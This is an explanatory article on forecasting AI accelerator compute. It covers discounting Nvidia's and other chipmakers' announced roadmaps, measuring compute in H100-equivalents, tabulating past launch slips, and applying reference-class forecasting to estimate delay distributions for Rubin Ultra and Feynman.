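# Discounting announced chip roadmaps and setting uncertainty ranges in forecasts of AI compute

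## Defining what is being forecast

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the vast number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs, and Google calls its own TPUs. A roadmap is a chipmaker's public statement of which products it plans to release, when, and with what performance. Chipmakers publish roadmaps years before they can sell the products, partly so that the companies that build servers and data centres around the chips can plan too.

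Many forecasts of AI computing power start from chip roadmaps because few other public documents extend two years ahead. But a roadmap usually gives one date and one performance figure for each product, without probabilities, and its publisher wants to sell the product. Discounting a roadmap means replacing each date and performance figure with a distribution, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The forecaster first has to define what is being forecast, and this takes more work for accelerators than one might expect.

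Part of the difficulty is that an accelerator is assembled from several components. The processor consists of one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the dies and feeds them data; Nvidia's Rubin chips use the HBM4 generation. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit, called the package. The main packaging method is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Most buyers get the packages in rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of dozens of accelerators that work as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72. A shortage or fault at any of these stages can delay the finished product, even if the dies are good.

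### Nvidia's announced sequence

Nvidia has extended its roadmap a year at a time. It first showed the Rubin generation in June 2024, on a roadmap that ran to 2027, and added 2028 at its GTC conference the following year, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. The latest dates, from the November 2026 earnings call, are 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman, as summarised in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains the methods behind a sales dataset kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists the first shipments of chips already on sale before Rubin.

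| Generation | Date, as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Blackwell (B200) | First shipped late 2024 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | First shipped mid-2025 |
| Rubin | First shipped in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Announced for 2027 |
| Feynman | Announced for 2028 |

Rubin Ultra's design and schedule are uncertain. In March 2025, KitGuru reported that Nvidia planned it for the second half of 2027, with four GPU dies in each package. A year later, Jon Peddie Research reported that Rubin Ultra would come in a new rack called Kyber, targeted for 2027. Two unofficial reports followed. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a claim that Nvidia had reduced the number of dies to two. A week later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said the Kyber rack would arrive in 2028, more than twelve months late, according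 to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* that Nvidia denied the delay and said its chip roadmap was intact. Later that month, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, promised large volumes of Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber report, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

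A chip can ship on its roadmap date even if the rack planned for it is late. Suppose Nvidia ships Rubin Ultra in December 2027, but with two dies per package and in an older rack design. Nvidia would have met its date for a product of that name, but a forecaster who assumed Kyber racks full of four-die packages would have overestimated the processor silicon per package by a factor of two.

### From announcement to first customer use

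"When does it come out?" has at least five answers. Each is a milestone, a defined stage in the product's release.

| Milestone | What has happened | What a forecaster still does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | The company has named the product and given a date | Whether the product works |
| Samples | Selected partners have early units to test | Whether the design will change again |
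| First shipment | The first units for sale have left for customers | How many will follow, and how fast |
| Volume production | Factories make the product in large numbers | When customers can switch it on |
| First customer use | A customer runs real work on it | How many other customers can do the same |

The order of the middle rows can vary, and companies word their promises loosely. In March 2025, GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* reported that Nvidia would "ship" the Vera Rubin system (Rubin GPUs paired with a processor called Vera) in the second half of 2026. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* described Nvidia as preparing to "ramp production" in the same period. Shipping and ramping production are different milestones, and a company could meet one on time and miss the other.

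Suppose a chipmaker promises that a new chip will be "available in the second half" of the year. Partners get samples in May, the first paid units ship in September, a cloud company runs work on them in November, and the factories reach volume production the following March. The chipmaker has kept its promise if "available" means first shipment or first customer use, but missed it by three months if it means volume production, which is what a forecaster of total compute mostly cares about.

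Blackwell is a real example of this gap. It first shipped in late 2024, and You and colleagues estimate that it brought in about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. It reached nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the following quarter. So "Blackwell arrives in 2024" was right if it meant the first shipment, but wrong if it meant that most of the accelerators Nvidia sold in 2024 would be Blackwells.

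Nvidia's own terms for Rubin's progress shifted during its 2026 release. In its results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia described Vera Rubin as "now in full production". It first reported a shipment a quarter later, on 17 November, when it announced that the Vera Rubin rack "has shipped". The November press release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, also lists racks running at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and others, general availability at Oracle's cloud, and racks "coming online soon" at another customer, SpaceXSI. By that date, Rubin had reached first customer use at several companies but not yet at SpaceXSI.

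The word "production" is also ambiguous. In the roadmap statements it means the factory's output, but Kerravala means the customer's live service when writing that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell needed.

A chip's first shipments can be large. Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter. The rise in output from first shipments to full volume, called the ramp, is steeper for some generations than for others, so a first-shipment date alone is a poor guide to the year's total output.

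### The unit of compute

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in late 2022. You et al. define it by peak dense 8-bit operations per second. "Peak" is the chip's rated maximum, which real workloads do not reach. "Dense" means that the rating excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. "8-bit" is the size of the numbers in the calculation. In their dataset, an H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The older A100 is equivalent to roughly 0.32 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 to about two thirds of an H100e.

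The choice of measure can change the figure for a single machine by a factor of three. The Vera Rubin rack that GIXtools described in 2025 had headline figures of 3.6 exaflops with 4-bit numbers and 1.2 exaflops with 8-bit numbers (an exaflop here is a billion billion operations per second). Measures of peak arithmetic also leave out memory. The H200 and the H100 count as roughly the same in H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

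This omission is large for running models as agents, where memory and the links between chips often limit speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. H100e is still the sensible unit for most forecasts because nearly every chip has rated figures, but a forecast in H100e covers rated arithmetic rather than useful work.

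Even "one GPU" needs a definition. A Blackwell package contains two dies, and in March 2025 Huang said that Blackwell "was named wrong" and began counting each die as a GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. The six million Blackwell GPUs he later said had shipped through October 2025 were therefore three million packages, as You and colleagues point out. Rack names changed with the counting method. The Vera Rubin "NVL144" on the 2025 roadmap had 144 dies in 72 packages and went on sale as the NVL72, whereas the Kyber "NVL144" on the 2026 roadmap has 144 packages, according to Tom's Hardware. Multiplying a per-package performance figure by a count of dies overstates the total by a factor of two.

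### Flow, stock and ranges

Flow is the compute shipped in a period. Stock is all the compute that exists at a given date, or the accumulated flow minus whatever owners have retired. Epoch AI estimates that the flow has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If it had always grown at that rate and nobody had retired a chip, the last twelve months' shipments would make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of the stock. The two quantities are close enough in size that a forecaster could confuse them, and the resulting error would be large enough to ruin the forecast.

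A forecast of either one should be a distribution. A percentile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability, so the outcome has a 50% chance of falling below the median. The 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which leaves a 5% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above.

Estimates of past sales need ranges as well. For the A100s that Nvidia shipped in the first quarter of 2022, the dataset that You and colleagues document gives a median of 147,645 units and a 90% range from 113,423 to 191,482, which is within a factor of about 1.3 of the median. That estimate dates from January 2026, nearly four years after the quarter it describes. Errors in separate quarters partly cancel when the quarters are added together, but a forecaster who offers a much tighter range for a year that has not begun needs to justify it.

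### The compute identity

With the unit fixed, the compute shipped in a period follows from an identity, a formula that holds by definition:

compute shipped = sum over products of (units shipped × performance per unit)

Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the combined compute of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The rise in units accounts for a factor of 1.65. The remaining factor of about 1.2 (2 ÷ 1.65) comes from a shift to more powerful chips, which raised the average from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100e per chip.

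Chips in transit or in a warehouse compute nothing. For compute that customers can use, the identity needs two more terms, the share of units that customers install and the lag between shipment and switching on:

compute switched on = sum over products of (share installed × units shipped one lag earlier × performance per unit)

A roadmap covers only some of these terms. Its performance claims help estimate performance per unit, and its dates indicate when a product can start adding to the total. It leaves open how many units will ship, what share customers will install and how long installation will take. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Feynman ships on the announced day and delivers exactly the announced performance, set here at 15 H100e per unit. If Nvidia ships 500,000 units in 2028, they add 7.5 million H100e. If it ships 2 million, they add 30 million. The added compute differs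 by a factor of four, although the roadmap was accurate in both cases.

The identity also shows why a forecaster has to define the quantity, unit, milestone and dates before applying a discount. Without those definitions, the forecaster can't tell whether a correction removes an error or adds one. For example, the 4-bit figure for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is about three times its 8-bit figure because the two are in different units, and both are correct. A forecaster who mistook the gap for exaggeration might wrongly cut every future Nvidia claim by two thirds. Similarly, if past delays are measured from the promised first shipment to actual customer use, they already include installation time, so adding an installation lag would count those months twice.

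### The running example

The example from here on is a forecast, made in December 2026, of how much compute Nvidia will ship in calendar 2028, measured in H100e.

The quantity is a flow of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, including every generation still on sale that year. It excludes gaming GPUs and chips for cars, as Epoch AI's dataset does. Shipments to China count, although Nvidia often leaves them out of its own figures. Huang's total of six million excluded China, and the revenue outlook in the release that TechPowerUp reprinted assumes no data-centre compute sales there. The unit is peak dense 8-bit performance relative to an H100, with each package counted once. Hardware counts when it ships, so a rack that leaves in December 2028 counts in full even if its buyer switches it on the following March.

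Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so fiscal 2028 runs from roughly February 2027 to January 2028. Kerravala reports that management raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to about 75%. That outlook applies almost entirely to calendar 2027. Eleven of the twelve months in the example fall in fiscal 2029.

The forecast will give a median and a 90% range. The closest thing to a correct answer will be an estimate like Epoch AI's, which calculates units from Nvidia's revenue and prices and allocates the figures for financial quarters to calendar quarters. That estimate will have its own range. The last figures it needs, for the quarter ending in January 2029, will come out some weeks after that quarter closes.

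## Building a record of past delays

How much compute Nvidia ships in 2028 depends partly on whether Rubin Ultra and Feynman arrive on their announced dates, and the obvious evidence is whether earlier products arrived on time. A slip is the time between the promised date of a milestone and the date the company reached it, and it is negative if the product came early. A set of slips can justify a haircut, which is a reduction applied to an announced figure because such figures have tended to be optimistic.

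Each entry needs the date of the company's promise, the milestone it promised, the window it gave and the date it reached that milestone, with a source for each. For example, Nvidia said in March 2022 that the H100 would be available from the third quarter, according to insideHPC's *At GTC NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022). insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 'AI Infrastructure' Systems* (2022) reported that Nvidia gave the same quarter for the DGX H100, a complete server built around the chip.

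On 20 September, Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production* that the chip was in full production but would not ship that quarter. Other companies' servers would ship in October, and Nvidia's own server, the DGX, in the first quarter of 2023. Production was therefore on time, but the first customers waited a few extra weeks and DGX buyers faced a delay of about half a year. An entry that recorded only that the H100 missed the third quarter would omit nearly all of this detail.

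### The Blackwell delay of 2024

Nvidia's October 2023 roadmap listed Blackwell without a clear date. The Next Platform had expected the chip between March and May 2024, based on Nvidia's two-year release cycle, but after the roadmap it guessed late 2024, possibly slipping into early 2025. Nvidia gave a precise schedule on its May 2024 earnings call. Production shipments would come in the second quarter and ramp up in the third, and customers' data centres would be running in the fourth. CIO Dive attributes the statement to Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, while Quartz attributes it to Huang. These are probably fiscal quarters, which Nvidia's executives normally use on earnings calls, and the second ran from 29 April to 28 July.

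In early August 2024, The Information reported a design flaw in an upcoming Nvidia chip. Two people who help produce the chip and its servers expected a delay of three months or more, according to *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024). Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week, and large shipments looked unlikely before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia responded that production was on track to ramp up later in 2024.

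*Design Issues May Postpone Launch of NVIDIA's Advanced Blackwell AI Chips*, a news post by Nomad76, reports that TSMC had found the problem in the die that connects two Blackwell GPUs. A redesign meant another production test at TSMC before mass production. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia had only just moved its main data-centre GPUs from one die to several.

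The post also relayed a separate explanation from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said that Blackwell needed CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's packaging, and that TSMC was still installing its first capacity for it. Patel expected supply to fall well short of plans through the first half of 2025. If both accounts were right, fixing the die would not have been enough to restore the original volumes.

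In late August Nvidia confirmed part of this, saying it had changed the GPU's mask, the patterned plate used to print circuits onto a wafer, to raise the yield, or share of chips that work. In written commentary quoted in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*, Kress said the ramp would start in the fourth quarter, with several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue. She also said Nvidia had shipped customer samples in the second quarter, but in May the company had promised production shipments for that quarter. Huang later said the chip had worked but the yield was low, and called it "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*.

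Nvidia earned $11.0 billion from Blackwell in the fourth fiscal quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now*. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates Blackwell's release to early December. A quarter later, Blackwell made up about 70% of compute revenue, and Nvidia called the transition from Hopper nearly complete. But sales of the older H100 and H200 rose again the following quarter, according to Epoch AI.

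Against the May schedule, Blackwell's first production shipments came about six months after the middle of the promised quarter, and the ramp came about three months late. But Nvidia had also announced, more loosely, that shipments would begin in the second half of 2024. Oreskovic (2024) noted in *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall* that Blackwell was on time by that promise, though at the late end of the range. The press report of "three months or more" and Nvidia's reply that it was on track were both roughly correct.

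The GB200 racks took longer to become available than the chips. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, Kress described the racks as complex to build and said they were now generally available, nearly six months after the first chips came out. By then the largest cloud companies were each installing almost 1,000 racks a week on average.

### How the milestone changes the slip

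Nvidia made a simpler promise for Rubin. In March 2025 it scheduled the chip for the second half of 2026, whose midpoint is 1 October. The table measures five milestones against that one date.

| Rubin milestone | Date | Slip in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia says it is in production | January 2026 | −9 |
| First samples reach customers | Late February 2026 | −7 |
| Racks running at partners | By late August 2026 | −1 |
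| First reported shipments | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | −0.5 |
| General availability at Oracle and Google Cloud | By 17 November 2026 | +1.5 at most |

The first two rows are in the right order, though they look reversed. Nvidia confirmed production in January and sampling in February, as Shilov noted, and 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* places the first samples in the week of the February earnings call. Nvidia announced production again in March and at the end of May, when shipments were still not due until the autumn. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) added the word "again" to its headline. A forecaster who treated "in production" as the arrival date would have recorded Nvidia as nine months early.

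The later rows come from Nvidia's results. Its August release mentioned racks running at partners, one quarter before the company reported that it had begun shipping. The record shows no slip in volume production yet. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing* summarises guidance from earlier in 2026, which put the volume ramp in the fourth quarter and wider growth in the first half of 2027.

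### First promise or latest promise

Companies revise their dates as a launch approaches, so almost every product looks punctual when measured against the latest promise. Blackwell, for example, had no delay against the August 2024 schedule. Measuring from the first promise avoids this problem, but a first promise can be too vague to use. Nvidia's October 2023 roadmap listed an unnamed successor to Blackwell, labelled X100, for 2025. If X100 was the chip Nvidia later called Rubin, it arrived about 14 months late, counting from mid-2025. If Blackwell Ultra replaced X100, Nvidia was on time but with a smaller upgrade.

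A better approach is to give every promised date its own row and record its lead, meaning how far in advance the company gave the date. The forecaster can then use past promises whose lead matches that of the promise being assessed. In December 2026, for example, the middle of Rubin Ultra's 2027 window is about 7 months away, and the middle of Feynman's 2028 window is about 19 months away. Several rows for one product still count as one case, because the same fault delayed the product each time.

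### Midpoint or end of the window

A promise of "the second half" can be treated as 1 October, the midpoint, or as 31 December, the end. The end is the fairer test of whether a company kept its word. For forecasting, either will do as long as the old and new windows are equally wide. If they are not, the two methods give different dates:

end-based date − midpoint-based date = (width of new window − width of old window) ÷ 2

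The H100 reached customers in October 2022, about two months after the midpoint of its promised quarter and half a month after the quarter ended. Nvidia has promised Feynman for 2028, a window of twelve months instead of three. If Feynman slips by as much as the H100 did, it will arrive at the start of September 2028 counting from the midpoint of its window, or in the middle of January 2029 counting from the end. These dates differ by (12 − 3) ÷ 2, or 4.5 months, so the choice of method determines whether Feynman contributes to the 2028 total for four months or not at all.

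It is therefore best to compare windows of similar width. If the record has none, the forecaster should calculate both dates and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

### Cancelled, renamed and reduced products

A cancelled product should stay in the record even though it has no arrival date, because omitting it would leave out the worst outcome. It should be marked as never having arrived, along with the time between the promised date and the cancellation, which is a minimum for the slip.

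Forecasters should track renamed products by their place in the sequence. The 2023 roadmap listed a B100, but Epoch AI presumes that few were sold because buyers mostly took the B200 in racks. Someone tracking only the name "B100" would miss the rest of the Blackwell generation, which sold in the millions.

Companies can also meet a date by delivering less. During the Blackwell delay, according to Nomad76, there were rumours that Nvidia was considering a single-GPU version to speed up delivery. If it had done so, the right record would have been a small delay in the date column and a shortfall in a separate performance column. Converting the shortfall into extra months of delay would count it twice if the forecaster also discounts performance.

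### The table of slips

Besides the H100, Blackwell and Rubin, two Nvidia products have both a dated promise and an arrival date: the H200 and the GB300. Epoch AI puts the A100's first shipments in June 2020, but there is no earlier dated promise for it. Nvidia promised that the H200 would be available from server makers and cloud companies starting in the second quarter of 2024. Huang had hand-delivered a first system to OpenAI by late May, according to CIO Dive, which mislabels the H200 as a Blackwell product. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Changes To Blackwell AI GPUs* reported that H200 servers became generally available in late August.

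The GB300, the system built on Blackwell Ultra, went more smoothly. In February 2025, Nvidia promised a stronger version of Blackwell for later that year. Sampling began in early May, and Epoch AI dates the first shipments to mid-2025.

In the table, lead is the time from the promise to the midpoint of the window, and slips are rounded to the nearest half month. Where only the quarter is known, the calculation uses its midpoint, so those slips could be off by about a month and a half either way.

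| Product and milestone | Promise | Lead, months | Reached | Slip from midpoint | Slip from end | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, first shipment | None on record | – | June 2020 | – | – | Epoch AI |
| H100, first partner systems | March 2022, for Q3 2022 | 5 | October 2022 | +2 | +0.5 | insideHPC; Smith |
| DGX H100, first shipment | March 2022, for Q3 2022 | 5 | Rescheduled to Q1 2023 | +6 | +4.5 | insideHPC; Smith |
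| H200, general availability | November 2023, for Q2 2024 | 6 | Late August 2024 | +3.5 | +2 | NVIDIA; Wccftech |
| Blackwell, production shipments | May 2024, for fiscal Q2 | 1 | Early December 2024 | +6 | +4 | CIO Dive; TechTarget |
| Blackwell, ramp | May 2024, for fiscal Q3 | 4 | Fiscal Q4 (to January 2025) | +3 | +1.5 | CIO Dive; Constellation Research |
| GB300, first shipment | February 2025, for later in 2025 | 5 | Mid-2025 | −1 | −6 | TechTarget; Epoch AI |
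| Rubin, first shipment | March 2025, for second half of 2026 | 18 | Quarter to October 2026 | −0.5 | −3.5 | GIXtools; NVIDIA |

The next table covers other companies. Its dates are commonly reported but not individually sourced, so the rows are provisional and excluded from any count. A forecaster should check the dates against the original announcements before relying on them.

| Product | Promise | Lead, months | Outcome | Rough slip from midpoint |
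| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI300X | June 2023, for Q4 2023 | 5 | Launched December 2023 | +0.5 |
| AMD MI325X | June 2024, for Q4 2024 | 5 | Production shipments in Q4; most servers from Q1 2025 | 0 for chips, +3 for servers |
| AMD MI350 | October 2024, for second half of 2025 | 12 | Volume production from June 2025 | −3.5 |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | November 2019, for 2021 | 19 | Installed in its main customer's machine by June 2023 | +24 |
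| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022, for 2024 | 28 | Withdrawn from sale plans, January 2025 | Never reached; at least +7 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Date of promise unclear, for 2025 | – | Introduced January 2026 | +7 |

Intel's two cases are the worst. Ponte Vecchio was the accelerator for Aurora, a US government supercomputer due in 2021, but the last of Aurora's processors were not installed until mid-2023. In October 2023, The Next Platform still described Falcon Shores as the planned successor to Intel's Gaudi line. By then Intel had delayed it from 2024 to 2025. In January 2025 Intel decided to use it only as an internal test chip, and never sold it.

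In June 2025, press reports said that mass production of Microsoft's second Maia accelerator had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 into 2026. Microsoft introduced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026. Microsoft designs Maia chips for its own data centres and doesn't sell them, so it has less reason than Nvidia or AMD to publish dates, and the original plan is known mainly through the reports of its delay.

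### Biases in the record

That last point is an example of a wider problem, which is that news outlets report delays but mostly ignore punctual releases. Fortune, TechRadar and other outlets ran headlines about Blackwell's flaw, while Nvidia mentioned the start of GB300 sampling in half a sentence on an earnings call. If, to use invented numbers, five out of ten products ship late, a forecaster who relies on news searches might find all five late ones but only two of the punctual ones, and conclude that 71% of products are late instead of 50%.

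Lists of released products have the opposite fault, because they omit products that never shipped. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, analyse Nvidia's data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s through 2025. Their list is suitable for measuring how quickly performance has grown, but a list of this kind can't include a product like Falcon Shores.

Companies also restate dates without saying so. The Next Platform noticed that Nvidia's October 2023 roadmap placed the A100 in 2021 and Hopper in 2023, although the A100 came out in 2020 and Hopper was shipping in late 2022. One reader suggested that the years were fiscal, and the article's author disagreed. Either way, promised dates should come from documents published when the promises were made, because anyone who took Hopper's date from that chart would have recorded the H100 as early.

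Some delays never appear in published roadmaps. The Next Platform suspected that Nvidia was using the same roadmap to cover for a Blackwell delay that had already happened, with the H200 as a stopgap. If so, Nvidia missed an unpublished internal date, and Blackwell's true slip was longer than any in the table.

The best protection against the first two biases is to pick the products before looking at the outcomes. A forecaster can take every accelerator on an old roadmap and follow each one until it ships or the company drops it.

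### What the cases support

Nvidia's five dated generations (H100, H200, Blackwell, GB300 and Rubin) ranged from about one month early to six months late, and three of the five were late under either treatment of the window. This is enough evidence to reject both applying no discount to Nvidia's dates and assuming that they are routinely off by a year. But five cases are too few to show reliably how often Nvidia is late, since reclassifying one late product as on time would lower the late share from 60% to 40%.

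Some chipmakers may be more punctual than others, but these cases can't establish that. AMD looks punctual and Intel looks very late, but Intel made its announcements 19 and 28 months ahead, while AMD made its announcements at most 12 months ahead. Announcing earlier leaves more time for delays, so some of the apparent difference may come from lead time alone.

There is slightly better evidence that complete systems slip more than chips. The DGX H100 was due months after other companies' H100 servers, and GB200 racks became generally available well after the first Blackwell chips. Networking, which large systems also need, has its own delays. In 2023 The Next Platform found that Nvidia's 800-gigabit products were about a year behind the schedule the company had given it in 2020.

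But the Rubin rack and the GB300, which both reused earlier work, arrived on time. Rubin's rack is the third generation of an existing design, according to GamesBeat, and NVIDIA built the GB300 to fit the same space and electrical connections as the GB200. Blackwell, by contrast, combined a new multi-die chip, a newer kind of packaging and a new rack. How much of a product is new may therefore predict its delay better than whether it is a chip or a rack. The disputed report of a delay to Kyber, another new rack, would fit that pattern.

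Rubin Ultra is about 7 months from the middle of its window. The closest matches are the H100, H200 and GB300, which ranged from 1 month early to 3.5 months late. Far fewer chips match Feynman's lead of 19 months. At a similar lead, Rubin was half a month early, Ponte Vecchio was about two years late, and the X100 was either on time or 14 months late, depending on which chip it became.

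## Turning past delays into a probability distribution for a date

A forecaster can estimate when Feynman will ship by studying its design, its suppliers and Nvidia's statements about it, or by looking up how late similar chips were and assuming that Feynman will be about as late. Reference-class forecasting starts from the delays of similar chips (the reference class) and uses the details of Feynman only to adjust the estimate.

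### Where the method comes from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) described the problem the method is meant to solve, the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky blamed this on thinking through a plan piece by piece. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late materials or freak weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. If a chip has to pass through twelve independent stages, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance of some delay is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

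Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such intuitive estimates predict outcomes, expressed as a correlation ρ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The last step moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

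In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. To estimate ρ, the publisher considers how often they could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If they could do so 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

Knowing about a particular case also narrows the range of likely outcomes, but by less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, where ρ is the correlation between what is known about the case and its outcome. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%.

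Kahneman and Tversky also recommended predicting overruns instead of totals, because this makes projects in different technologies easier to compare. That is a good reason to record slips instead of development times. They admitted that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) reviews later evidence, which is mostly favourable. In a comparison on 56 construction projects, reference-class forecasts of cost and time beat two standard methods, and cost forecasts were most accurate when the reference class consisted of the same company's projects.

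### Uplifts for cost and time

The British government made the idea routine through optimism-bias uplifts, which are percentages that planners add to an estimate because past estimates were too low. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, derived uplifts for construction costs from completed projects. Data from 172 roads imply that a planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget should add 15%, and one who accepts only a 20% risk should add 32%. For rail, the figures are 40% and 57%.

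Consultants first applied the uplifts in October 2004, to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a 25% allowance, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* includes uplifts for project duration. For equipment and development, the category closest to chips, the upper uplift is 54% and the lower is 10%. The upper figure is the historical average at an early planning stage, so a project can easily exceed it. The lower figure is a target for projects that have dealt with the usual causes of delay. In the guidance's worked example, a 39% uplift raises the estimated duration of a specialist building from 28 months to 38.9 months. Planners who deal with some of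 the causes of delay can reduce that to 36.3 months.

Oxford Global Projects later collected schedule overruns for much larger classes, measured from the decision to go ahead:

| Class | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| IT, international | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% |
| Rolling stock (trains) | 20 | 0% | 0% |

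The international IT projects show why a single correction for delay is not enough. At least half of them finished on time or early, so an uplift based on the median would be zero, but the average overrun was 28% because some projects were extremely late. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) argued in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* for using the average in economic appraisals. A compute forecaster is better off keeping the whole distribution, because a chip that slips from November 2028 to January 2029 contributes nothing to the 2028 total.

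### Months or percentages

To apply an old slip to a new product, the forecaster has to decide how slips scale. An additive slip carries over the number of months. A proportional slip carries over the slip as a share of the lead:

additive: new slip = old slip

proportional: new slip = (old slip ÷ old lead) × new lead

The H100 was 2 months late on a lead time of 5 months, and Feynman's lead time is now 19 months. Feynman would also be 2 months late if delays are a fixed length, but 7.6 months late (40% of 19) if they are proportional to lead time.

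Proportional slips suit construction, where planners measure every project from the same kind of starting point. They also make sense if delays accumulate steadily over time. But they are unreliable when the past chip's lead was short. Blackwell was six months late on a lead of one month, a proportional slip of 600%. The same proportion would delay Feynman by nine and a half years.

The recorded slips don't grow reliably with lead time. With lead times of about a year and a half, Rubin came slightly early and Intel's Ponte Vecchio came about two years late. Additive slips are therefore the better default here, with proportional slips as a check. If most past cases have much shorter lead times than the new product, as they do for Feynman, additive slips may be too optimistic.

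### From slips to percentiles

The simplest way to get a distribution is to sort the slips and read off their percentiles. The most useful are the 50th, for a central date, and the 80th, for a cautious one.

The forecaster can instead fit a smooth curve, but it has to allow negative slips because chips sometimes arrive early. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for delays, covers only positive numbers, so the forecaster can add a fixed number of months to every slip before fitting and subtract it afterwards.

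The slips of Nvidia's five dated generations, measured from the midpoint of the promised window, are −1, −0.5, 2, 3.5 and 6 months. Adding 6 months to each, fitting a lognormal and subtracting the 6 months again gives a median slip of 1.6 months, an 80th percentile of 4.3 and a 95th percentile of 7.9. The 95th percentile is larger than any slip in the data, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The curve's centre and width are estimated from only five cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the 95th percentile to about 12 months.

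### What a small sample can support

There is a simple formula for how little a small sample reveals about extreme delays. Suppose the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster has no reason to expect any particular one to be later than the others. With *n* past cases there are *n* + 1 in total, and each is equally likely to have the largest slip. The chance that the next slip exceeds every past slip is therefore

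1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

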